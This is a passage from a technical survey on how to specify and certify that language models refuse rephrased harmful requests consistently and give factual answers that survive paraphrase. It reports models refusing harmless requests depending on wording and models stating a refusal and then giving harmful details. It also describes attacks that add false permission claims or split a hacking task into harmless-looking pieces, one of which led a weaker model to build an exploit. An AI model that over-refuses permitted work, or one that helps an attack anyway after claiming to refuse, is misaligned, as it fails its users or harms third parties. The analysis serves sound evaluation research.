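None of these methods gives a guarantee that is certain and covers both every prompt and a whole set of forbidden responses. Each result is also relative to the chosen oracle or reference model, because the proofs hold whether or not that choice is a good one.

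BEAVER's privacy oracle, for instance, rejects any response that contains a listed email address. The prompts give the model five names with their addresses, all from the same email provider or company as the target's. A model therefore counts as leaking an address even if it guessed the address from the pattern rather than memorising it. For toxicity, the result depends on the classifier's threshold. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for the same Llama-3.1-8B model from 243 to 201.

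An oracle can also accept a response only because it is incomplete. When Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reasoned about the code tasks, the oracle accepted 164 of its draft programs, but BEAVER certified the final answer as risky after 80 of these. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the oracle had found nothing insecure because the draft stopped before the security-relevant line. The 80 cases therefore don't show that the model often abandoned a secure plan.

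VALID depends on its reference model in the same way. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, so a reference model trained on tax advice may give it a high probability. Since $G$ doesn't take the prompt as input, the filter may also accept this answer when the user has asked how often to shower. Emde and colleagues add that a small reference model may not distinguish a statement from its opposite. A medical chatbot could then give dangerous advice while staying within its certified bounds, because the bounds restrict the subject of the advice, not its correctness.

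## How would consistent refusal of rephrased harmful requests be specified?

The methods in the previous section take the input and output sets as given. To specify consistent refusal, one must choose both sets and the probability of refusal required for each prompt.

Suppose the harmful request $r$ is for help getting into a neighbour's wireless network without permission. Let $X_r$ be a set of its rephrasings, $S$ the set of responses that count as refusing, and $P_x(S)$ the probability that the model answers the prompt $x$ with a member of $S$. The specification is then

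$$\forall x \in X_r:\; P_x(S) \ge \tau.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.99, at most one response in 100 may fall outside $S$, whichever rephrasing the model receives. Requiring this only on average across rephrasings would be too weak, since an attacker needs just one rephrasing on which the model fails.

For a short list of rephrasings, sampling can establish the stronger claim. A run of 299 refusals bounds the failure rate on one prompt at 1% with 95% confidence. Fifty prompts give 50 chances of a lucky run, so the tester can divide the 5% risk among them and allow each prompt 0.1%. Each prompt then needs

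$$n = \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.99} \approx 688$$

refusals in a row, or 34,400 in total. BEAVER, whose bounds would be certain, often reaches no verdict on refusals.

### When a rephrasing becomes a different request

Rephrasing a request can make refusal the wrong response if it also changes what the user wants to do, who it affects, whether those people have agreed to it, or how much detail the user wants.

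| Prompt | What has changed | In $X_r$? |
|---|---|---|
| The same request in slang, in formal English or in French | Wording only | Yes |
| A request for help getting back into one's own router | Whose network it is | No |
| The original request plus a claim to have the neighbour's permission | A purpose that the system cannot check | Unclear |
| A question about what kinds of attack exist | Level of detail | Probably not |
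| A request for one harmless-looking step of the method | How much of the task it covers | No |

The claim of permission is the hardest case. If it removes the prompt from $X_r$, an attacker can avoid the refusal requirement by adding one false sentence. If the prompt stays in $X_r$, the model must also refuse someone who is telling the truth. When the requested help is too dangerous to give to anyone, the specification can ignore stated purposes.

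For other requests, evidence about the user can come from outside the prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, says the company offers the same model under a second name, Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in some fields for vetted people and organisations. An input is then a pair made up of the prompt and the user's verified status, which the user can't change by typing. Claims inside the prompt still have some effect, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's previous release, Claude Opus 5.

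Adding more rephrasings to the specification would not cover a harmful request that is split into steps. In one outside test, Fable 5.1 received generic pieces of a hacking task but never the target or the overall goal. Its safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four succeeded only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. In three of those, the weaker model built the exploit from general material that Fable 5.1 had written. None of the pieces rephrased the harmful request, so a model could satisfy the specification on every prompt in $X_r$ and still contribute to the exploit.

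### How much refusal depends on wording

Two studies of ordinary or borderline requests illustrate how refusal can vary within a set of rephrasings. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (December 2025) generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from benchmarks of unnecessary refusal. They kept a paraphrase if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's, its character overlap with the original was at most 90%, and a combination of three safety classifiers gave it a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70. A score in that range is inconclusive, which makes the prompt a good test but doesn't establish that it is harmless.

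The group ran nine models on about 10,700 prompts at temperature 0 and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a cue such as "sorry" or "can't". For each refused prompt $r$, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, and gave each pair a confusion score:

$$CS(a, r) = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,Q + 0.5\,G.$$

Here $a$ is the answered prompt, and $D$ is the average distance between the embeddings of matched tokens. $Q$ is the average difference in the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. $G$ is the difference in perplexity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A refused prompt's confusion index is its average score over the five pairs, and a model's confusion rate is the share of its refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75. The group also report the standard deviation of the index, which they call confusion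 depth.

| Model | Prompts refused | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% |

Mistral and Qwen refused almost the same number of prompts (499 and 500), but Mistral's confusion rate was about 100 times as high. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a refusal rate can hide how erratic a model's refusals are. That is true in principle, but the factor of 100 comes largely from the threshold. Mistral's average index is only 10% higher than Qwen's. The threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's, so hardly any of Qwen's prompts exceed it, while many of Mistral's do.

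The score is also hard to interpret. It rises as the two prompts become less similar by the model's measure, although refusing only one of two nearly identical prompts would be the clearer contradiction. The five neighbours can come from anywhere in the collection, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt.

A specification needs a simpler measure, the share of paraphrase sets in which the model answers some prompts and refuses others. The refusal rate is a poor guide to this share. With about 5.4 prompts per set, 500 refusals could cover every prompt in about 93 sets, which would produce no contradictions. They could also be spread one per set over 500 sets, which would produce contradictions in a quarter of all sets.

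Rewording a request can greatly change how often a model refuses it. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They worded each question nine ways, from asking for a top three to asking whom the model would pick for a family member. The model never refused a list-style wording, but for doctors and nursing homes it refused the advice-style wordings 64% to 84% of the time.

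The model had no web search, and only 4% of the doctors it recommended matched a clinician in the right city. Even those matches appear to be coincidences of common names. The wording that always got an answer therefore mostly got invented doctors, and a refusal would have served the user better. The wordings may also ask for slightly different things, since choosing a doctor for a relative calls for a personal judgement that listing well-regarded doctors does not. Whoever writes the specification must therefore decide which response is right for each wording, because variation in refusal alone doesn't establish that.

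### A statement of refusal or an absence of harmful help

There are two obvious ways to define $S$. It can contain every response that includes a statement of refusal, or every response that gives no harmful help. The two definitions disagree about half of the cases:

| | Gives no harmful help | Gives harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| **States a refusal** | A plain refusal | A refusal followed by the instructions |
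| **States no refusal** | A change of subject, or safety information only | Ordinary compliance |

Casadio and colleagues give an example from the top right of this table, a chatbot that declined to give medical advice and then gave it. Recent models also do this. When Fable 5.1 failed Anthropic's tests of harmful requests, it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. An oracle that checks for a statement of refusal would accept both responses.

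In *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026), Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita measured how much the two definitions can differ. They took harmful prompts that a model usually refused, identified the word that contributed most to each refusal, and replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations. They could do this for 64% of the prompts, and for about a quarter no such synonym existed. Across eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, the replacement lowered the rate of explicit refusal by 8 to 23 percentage points. A guard model's harmfulness scores for the responses rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

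These figures have several possible explanations. The responses that no longer stated a refusal may still have been harmless, for example because they were vague or covered only safety. Or some of the original responses may have stated a refusal and then given harmful content, so losing the statement changed little. Zhang and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because they count a refusal followed by content as a refusal. The guard model may also have missed some of the harm. Finally, some synonyms may have made the request milder, since language models rather than people checked that the meaning stayed the same.

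Either of the first two explanations would be a reason not to define $S$ by whether a response states a refusal. If the new responses were harmless, this definition rejects acceptable responses, and if the old ones were harmful, it accepts dangerous ones. Better labelling would not help, because the labels record only whether a refusal is stated. The judge that identified refusals in this study already agreed almost perfectly with a second judge applying the same test.

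Defining $S$ by the absence of harmful help also reduces the effect of mistakes in $X_r$. If $X_r$ includes a harmless question by mistake, a model that answers it properly still passes, because the answer gives no harmful help. Under the other definition, the model would fail for giving that answer.

The definition allows a response that pretends to help but gives deliberately useless instructions, because such a response contains no harmful help. A developer who objects to deceiving users has to exclude it separately. Someone also has to decide how much practical detail counts as help. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use, so a public health worker might have passed some of them.

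The oracle also becomes harder to build, because recognising harmful help takes more judgement than recognising an apology. Guard models often classify a response differently when someone rewords it. Testing whether a response falls in a harmful region of a classifier's hidden layer would reproduce that classifier's mistakes.

### A second clause for harmless requests

A model that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" satisfies the specification so far, with probability 1 and under either definition of $S$. The specification needs a second clause to exclude it. Let $N_r$ be a set of harmless requests that resemble $r$, such as questions about recovering the password of one's own router, and let $H_x$ be the set of useful answers to $x$. The second clause is

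$$\forall x \in N_r:\; P_x(H_x) \ge \tau'.$$

Benchmarks already contain suitable material. The 450 prompts in Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. The lab marks the benchmark as saturated, so it no longer distinguishes between the best models. Verification would also require rephrasings of each harmless request, because wording affects these refusals too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most influential word in harmless prompts that most of the models refused, refusals fell by 5 to 29 points.

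The two clauses can contradict each other. Suppose the same ambiguous prompt is in both $X_r$ and $N_r$. If no response can be both a refusal and a useful answer, the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so no model can satisfy both clauses unless

$$\tau + \tau' \le 1.$$

With thresholds of 0.99 and 0.95, a single shared prompt makes the specification impossible to satisfy. The conflict may disappear if $S$ means "no harmful help", because some responses can then belong to both output sets. A general explanation of how to secure a wireless network, for example, may help an honest user without giving an attacker a method. If no such response exists, whoever writes the specification has to assign the prompt to one input set or leave it out of both.

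Developers face the same choice when they set safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could also be used to cause harm. A specification written before the change would have needed a different $N_r$ afterwards, even if nobody had retrained the model.

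*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines both requirements in one score. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tests each model on harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This avoids much of the difficulty of defining $X_r$ and $N_r$, but leaves the harder cases unmeasured.

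One combined score is still weaker than two clauses. Suppose the mean is an ordinary weighted average and refusals count for two thirds. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 0.90, and so does a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones. A specification with $\tau = 0.99$ would reject the second model for refusing too few harmful requests, however well it handled harmless ones.

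### Refusal rates in late 2026

Recent models refuse most harmful requests and very few harmless ones. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy, without the monitoring and filters that it adds in production:

| | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got no harmful help | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

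The failure rate on harmful requests was about 11 times as high without the system prompt of Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. Any certificate would therefore have to include the system prompt in its definition of the model. The prompt also caused a few unnecessary refusals, and the two clauses are meant to control this trade-off.

These results concern single messages. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without the system prompt and 94% with it. It responded harmlessly to 99.30% of potentially risky single messages on the subject, even without the prompt. The grading differs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a certificate for single messages shouldn't be read as covering conversations.

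The security company Gray Swan publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that one adversarial attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the figures in November 2026 were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 13% against the first model and 44% against the second. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the true figures could be higher.

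### What a benchmark score and a certificate each establish

A benchmark score covers a far wider range of behaviour than any current certificate. It can include thousands of different requests, full-length responses and conversations. It can also be measured on the largest commercial models together with their filters, and it lets people compare models. Benchmarks do not require access to a model's probabilities, which BEAVER needs and companies seldom provide in full.

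The same high average refusal rate can result from very different patterns of failure. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 harmful requests, each in one wording, and a model refuses 99% of them. The model may comply with ten of the requests however they are worded and refuse all the others. Or every request may have one wording in 100 that works, so an attacker who keeps rephrasing can get help with all 1,000. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that did well on standard benchmarks but had worst-case safety rates below 6% under attack.

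A certificate for one request over 50 listed rephrasings would rule out a high failure rate on each of those 50. It would not cover the other 999 requests or any unlisted wording of the same request. The list can be public because the claim concerns only the prompts on it. A benchmark, by contrast, loses value if its prompts end up in training data, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private. However, publishing the list would show attackers which wordings nobody had checked.

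Certifying one set of 50 rephrasings would take 34,400 responses, so certifying all 1,000 requests would take more than 34 million, each of which an oracle would have to judge. A developer could instead use a broad benchmark to find the kinds of request on which the model is least reliable, then certify a small number of those where a single failure would be most serious. The developer would have to write new rephrasings for the certificate and finalize the list before testing.

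## How would a factual answer that survives paraphrase be specified?

A specification of stable factual answers could require a model to answer every phrasing of a question correctly, to give answers that agree across phrasings, or to give the same mix of answers for every phrasing.

Let $X$ be a question's paraphrase set, $A$ the set of correct answers, and $p_x(c)$ the probability that the model answers the phrasing $x$ with the meaning $c$. The three specifications are

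$$\text{correctness:}\quad \forall x \in X:\; P_x(A) \ge \tau$$

$$\text{agreement:}\quad \forall x, x' \in X:\; \sum_c p_x(c)\, p_{x'}(c) \ge \tau$$

$$\text{same distribution:}\quad \forall x, x' \in X:\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c |p_x(c) - p_{x'}(c)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The sum in the second formula is the probability that two independent answers, one to each phrasing, mean the same thing. The third formula uses the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Checking correctness requires a reference answer from outside the model. Checking the other two properties requires only an oracle that sorts answers by meaning, so a model can satisfy them with false answers.

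### Agreement under random sampling

Suppose one wording of a question leads to answer A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and another wording leads to A with 0.7 and B with 0.3. If the model answers each wording once, the two answers agree with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66.$$

That looks like a large effect of wording, but two answers to the first wording agree only 0.82 of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and two answers to the second only 0.58. For any two distributions $p$ and $q$,

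$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_c p(c)^2 + \sum_c q(c)^2\Big) - \sum_c p(c)\,q(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \big(p(c) - q(c)\big)^2.$$

The left side is the average agreement of each wording with itself, minus the agreement between the wordings. Here it is 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04. Random sampling therefore accounts for 30 of the 34 percentage points of disagreement between the wordings, and the change of wording accounts for the other 4.

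The right measure depends on what the specification is for. If two colleagues who ask the same question in different words should get the same answer, agreement is the natural requirement. It is the probability that their answers match, which is 0.66 in the first example. Agreement is a poor measure of sensitivity to wording, because a model that gives A and B equally often for every phrasing scores only 0.5, even though wording has no effect on how often it gives each answer. The distance between the answer distributions is a better measure of sensitivity, since it is zero for this model and 0.2 in the first example.

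A high agreement threshold also requires the model to be nearly deterministic. If agreement is at least $\tau$ and $\tau$ is above 0.5, there must be one meaning that the model expresses with probability at least $\tau$ under each wording. If the model always gave its most probable answer, both wordings in the example would lead to A and the agreement would be 1.

### Testing for the same distribution

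In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare distributions of responses without a reference answer. They sample responses to two prompts and measure how similar the responses to the first prompt are to each other and to the responses to the second. They then shuffle the responses between the prompts to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

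The test can miss a difference between two wordings when there are only two possible answers. If the first wording produces each answer half the time, its responses match each other half the time. They also match the second wording's responses half the time, however often the second wording produces each answer. Running the test in both directions would catch a second wording that always produces the same answer. The similarity scores also come from sentence embeddings, which often fail to distinguish a statement from its negation.

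Requiring exactly equal answer distributions across paraphrases would be too strict. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings. They estimated the probability of "Yes" at 0.870 for one and 0.948 for the other, from 168,700 responses to each. With so many samples, a standard test rejects equality with near certainty. The paper describes the wordings as differing only in the dots in "R.A.", but the result's caption gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so a slight change in meaning may explain some of the gap.

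Their solution is to test whether a new wording's distribution is close to one produced by wordings the user already considers equivalent. This test can identify an unusual wording, but it is too lenient as a specification. If the accepted wordings lead to "Yes" with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.9, a new wording with a probability of 0.6 passes, even though the model is very inconsistent.

A fixed margin $\varepsilon$ avoids this problem. *GENIE* (2026), which proposes a measure of novelty in text, shows how to test whether a difference lies within a margin. The test assumes that the average difference is at least as large as the margin and accepts equivalence only if the data rule this out in both directions. Failing to find a difference would be weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the sample was small. However, *Say It Another Way* (2025) points out that a test of average correctness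 can miss sensitivity to paraphrase if some answers improve while others get worse. The margin therefore has to apply to each question separately.

### How often answers change

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The group discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original, or that either GPT-4.1-mini or an entailment model judged to differ in meaning. They decoded deterministically so that random sampling would not affect the results.

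Average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 percentage points, but answers to individual questions changed much more often. The group labeled each factual answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose label under the original wording differs from the most common label across all wordings.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Mismatch rate | Questions with at least two labels |
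|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

In the last row, taking the majority label left accuracy unchanged, so the gains equalled the losses. The study's highest mismatch rate was 23.3%, for Qwen 3 0.6B on MATH-500.

These rates don't measure how often a correct answer becomes wrong. Qwen 3 1.7B was almost never right on SimpleQA, so nearly all of its mismatches there must be switches between answering wrongly and declining to answer. Some disagreement also goes uncounted, because two different wrong answers are both labeled "incorrect".

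Some of the paraphrases may have changed the question's meaning. On GSM8K, human annotators agreed with the filter's verdicts on 92.4% of pairs. If the same share of paraphrases is valid and errors are independent, nearly half of all sets of eight contain at least one invalid paraphrase. When the group also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B. Invalid paraphrases may therefore explain a good part of the strongest models' inconsistency, but little of the weaker models'.

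Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues found similar instability in multiple-choice tests in an earlier study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2025). They gave 34 models about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording for 15% to 30% of the questions. The models' ranking hardly changed, so a benchmark can compare models reliably even if individual answers are unstable.

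Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51). Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they understand little of the question. A simpler explanation for the weakest models may be that they always chose the same option number, which would explain why four of them had identical accuracies on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%. A model that always chooses the same option number perfectly satisfies both agreement and the same-distribution requirement.

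### Paraphrases chosen to cause errors

Ordinary paraphrases may miss the wordings that cause the most trouble. *Hallucination-R1* trains a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to answer wrongly. The tests include only questions that the model under test answered correctly in their original wording. The larger of the two paraphrase generators produced these error rates:

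| Model tested | Questions from | Wrong on one paraphrase | Wrong on at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 | TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TruthfulQA | 48.0% | 87.0% |

If GPT-5's errors on SimpleQuestions were spread evenly and independently over the questions, about 41% of questions would have at least one error in five attempts. The measured figure is 26%, so the errors are probably concentrated on some questions, and those are where a certificate is most needed.

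The figures may be too high, because both training and testing relied on DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether paraphrases kept their meaning. The generator earned a reward when a paraphrase passed this check and caused an error, so it may have learned to change the meaning in ways that DeepSeek-V3 misses. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

### Consistency with related facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, ask whether a model also knows the facts surrounding an answer. For a question with $m$ related questions, their score is

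$$S = \hat{p}_0 \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i^{\,1/m},$$

where $\hat{p}_0$ is the share of sampled answers to the main question that are correct, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the same share for related question $i$. If the model always answers the main question correctly and gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, its score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. The score needs a reference answer for every question, so it extends correctness rather than agreement.

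In a pilot study, the group chose 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. The score gave some indication of which answers were fragile. In a later test with milder interference, accuracy fell by 17.6% for questions in the top 35% by score and by 28.8% for those in the bottom 35%.

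A prompt with misleading context isn't a paraphrase, since it adds information, so a certificate for a paraphrase set would not cover it. A specification that covered such prompts would have to define which context should change the answer, because a model ought to revise a false answer when a reliable document contradicts it.

### Answers that are hard to classify

The output set must also handle questions without a single short, permanent answer.

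| Difficulty | Example | Suitable output definition |
|---|---|---|
| Different levels of detail | "1969" and "20 July 1969" for the first Moon landing | Answers that the reference entails and that give at least the year |
| Several correct answers | "Phobos" and "Deimos" for a moon of Mars | All the meaning classes of correct answers |
| Facts that change | The name of a prime minister | Answers entailed by a reference for a stated date |
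| False presupposition | "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" | Responses that deny there was a second prize |
| Long answers | A biography with nine true claims and one false one | Responses with a required minimum of content and no unsupported claim |

Answers that differ in detail can fail a test for agreement that requires each to entail the other, because "20 July 1969" entails "1969" but not the reverse. Requiring only that answers don't contradict each other would not give clear classes, because "1969" is compatible with both "20 July 1969" and "3 May 1969", which contradict each other. Comparing only the year does give clear classes, but the correctness check must still use the whole answer, or the false date in May would pass.

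When a question has several correct answers, a model can answer every paraphrase correctly and still fail a requirement that its answers agree. Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a bank's assistant whose instructions change when "How do I close my savings account?" is reworded. Both sets of instructions might work, but the bank may want every customer to receive the same ones, in which case it can choose one answer as the reference.

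If a fact can change, a certificate that an answer is correct is valid only until the reference answer is out of date. An answer that includes its own date, such as "in March 2026 the prime minister was...", stays true. Xu and colleagues leave facts that change out of their study.

Systems that look up current facts may also retrieve different documents for different wordings of a question. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, the documents retrieved for two paraphrases overlapped by only 27% to 52% on average, depending on the benchmark. Giving Llama-3.1-8B the same documents for every paraphrase raised its agreement score on TriviaQA trivia questions from 77.8% to 88.5%. A certificate for the generator that assumes fixed documents therefore doesn't cover the whole system.

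If a question has a false presupposition, the input set should include only paraphrases that keep it. "Did Einstein win a second Nobel Prize?" doesn't assume that he did, so it isn't a paraphrase of the question in the table. Faghih and colleagues instruct their judge to check that two versions have the same assumptions. Whoever writes the specification must also decide whether "I don't know" is acceptable, since it avoids a false claim but leaves the user's mistake uncorrected.

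The meaning of a short answer can also depend on the question. Answering "yes" to "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) means the opposite of answering "yes" to "Can you rule out pneumothorax?". An oracle should turn each question and answer into a full statement before comparing them.

For long answers, the oracle has to check each claim. Requiring 90% of the claims to be true would accept the biography in the table, even though its false claim could be the most important one. Agreement must also be defined more loosely, because two accurate biographies may select different facts. The specification could require both to contain the same core facts and not contradict each other.

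### Does inconsistency show that the model knows the answer?

Faghih and colleagues estimate a model's latent knowledge as the share of questions it answers correctly in at least one phrasing. On some benchmarks, this share was about 30 percentage points higher than accuracy on the original wording. They argue that a model is very unlikely to name the capital of France by chance, because there are thousands of cities to choose from.

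For some questions, one correct answer across several phrasings is good evidence that a model knows a fact, but the result needs to be compared with guessing. A model that guesses independently on each of nine phrasings of a yes-or-no question will get at least one right 99.8% of the time. Even with a 5% chance of success per phrasing, it would get at least one right for 37% of questions. The same reasoning also applies to wrong answers. If a model names Australia's capital as "Canberra" for four phrasings and "Sydney" for five, one could equally conclude that it "knows" the capital is Sydney.

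If the knowledge is there, one should be able to retrieve it without already having the answer. Taking the majority label across phrasings seldom raised accuracy by much and often lowered it. Faghih and colleagues also asked models to write paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. This raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but mostly because they declined less often:

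| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Correct among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows almost no improvement. Inconsistency could therefore come from unreliable retrieval of stored knowledge or from guessing among a few plausible answers. To support the retrieval explanation, a study would have to show that the correct answer appears more often than equally plausible wrong ones. The distinction doesn't matter for a certificate, because correctness requires the right answer to every phrasing.

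### Training for agreement can entrench errors

The simplest way for a model to give consistent answers across paraphrases is to give the same answer to every question. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained a model that answers yes-or-no questions about X-rays. When they rewarded only agreement, the model answered "Yes" to every question and its accuracy fell to chance. When they also rewarded correct answers, the share of paraphrases that reversed the answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 82.3%.

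Agreement training doesn't always cause such a collapse. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* rewards each answer for being similar to the answers given to other paraphrases of the same question. This raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA from 42.0% to 51.5% without using any correct answers. Adding a reward for correctness raised accuracy to 60.0%.

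The method helps when the most common answer is right. In the example with two wordings, an answer of A to the first wording matches the answer to the second with probability 0.7, and an answer of B matches with probability 0.3. For answers to the second wording, the probabilities of matching the first are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Training therefore pushes the model towards A on both wordings. If B is the true answer, training removes the occasional correct response.

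The paper acknowledges that training can produce consistent errors but describes them as preferable to inconsistent ones, which are less predictable. But inconsistency is also a sign that an answer may be wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated with the same meaning in 15 random samples. Semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for the repeated errors was only 0.36 to 0.54, about what guessing would give (0.5). As models grew, repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, while other errors became much rarer.

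Training a model to resist misleading context carries a similar risk. Xu and colleagues train a model so that its answers with added context match those a frozen copy gives without it. Accuracy under misleading context rose to 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative. But the model is trained to match the frozen copy even when the copy is wrong, and the group warn that the method could make a model keep giving false information even when shown evidence that corrects it.

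Even training on correct answers may have a drawback. After *Hallucination-R1* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases, the model answered 16.9% of SimpleQuestions items correctly in every phrasing, up from 6.1%. But it answered 35.4% correctly in at least one phrasing, down from 38.3%. The model may have lost some facts, or just made fewer lucky guesses.

A developer who trains a model for agreement across paraphrases should therefore measure correctness on separate questions with known answers, and count how many errors the model repeats in every phrasing after training. Where no reference answers exist, the developer can compare the model's answers with a second model's. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Disagreements between two models identify answers that someone should check before using them as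 a reference, though they don't show which model is right.
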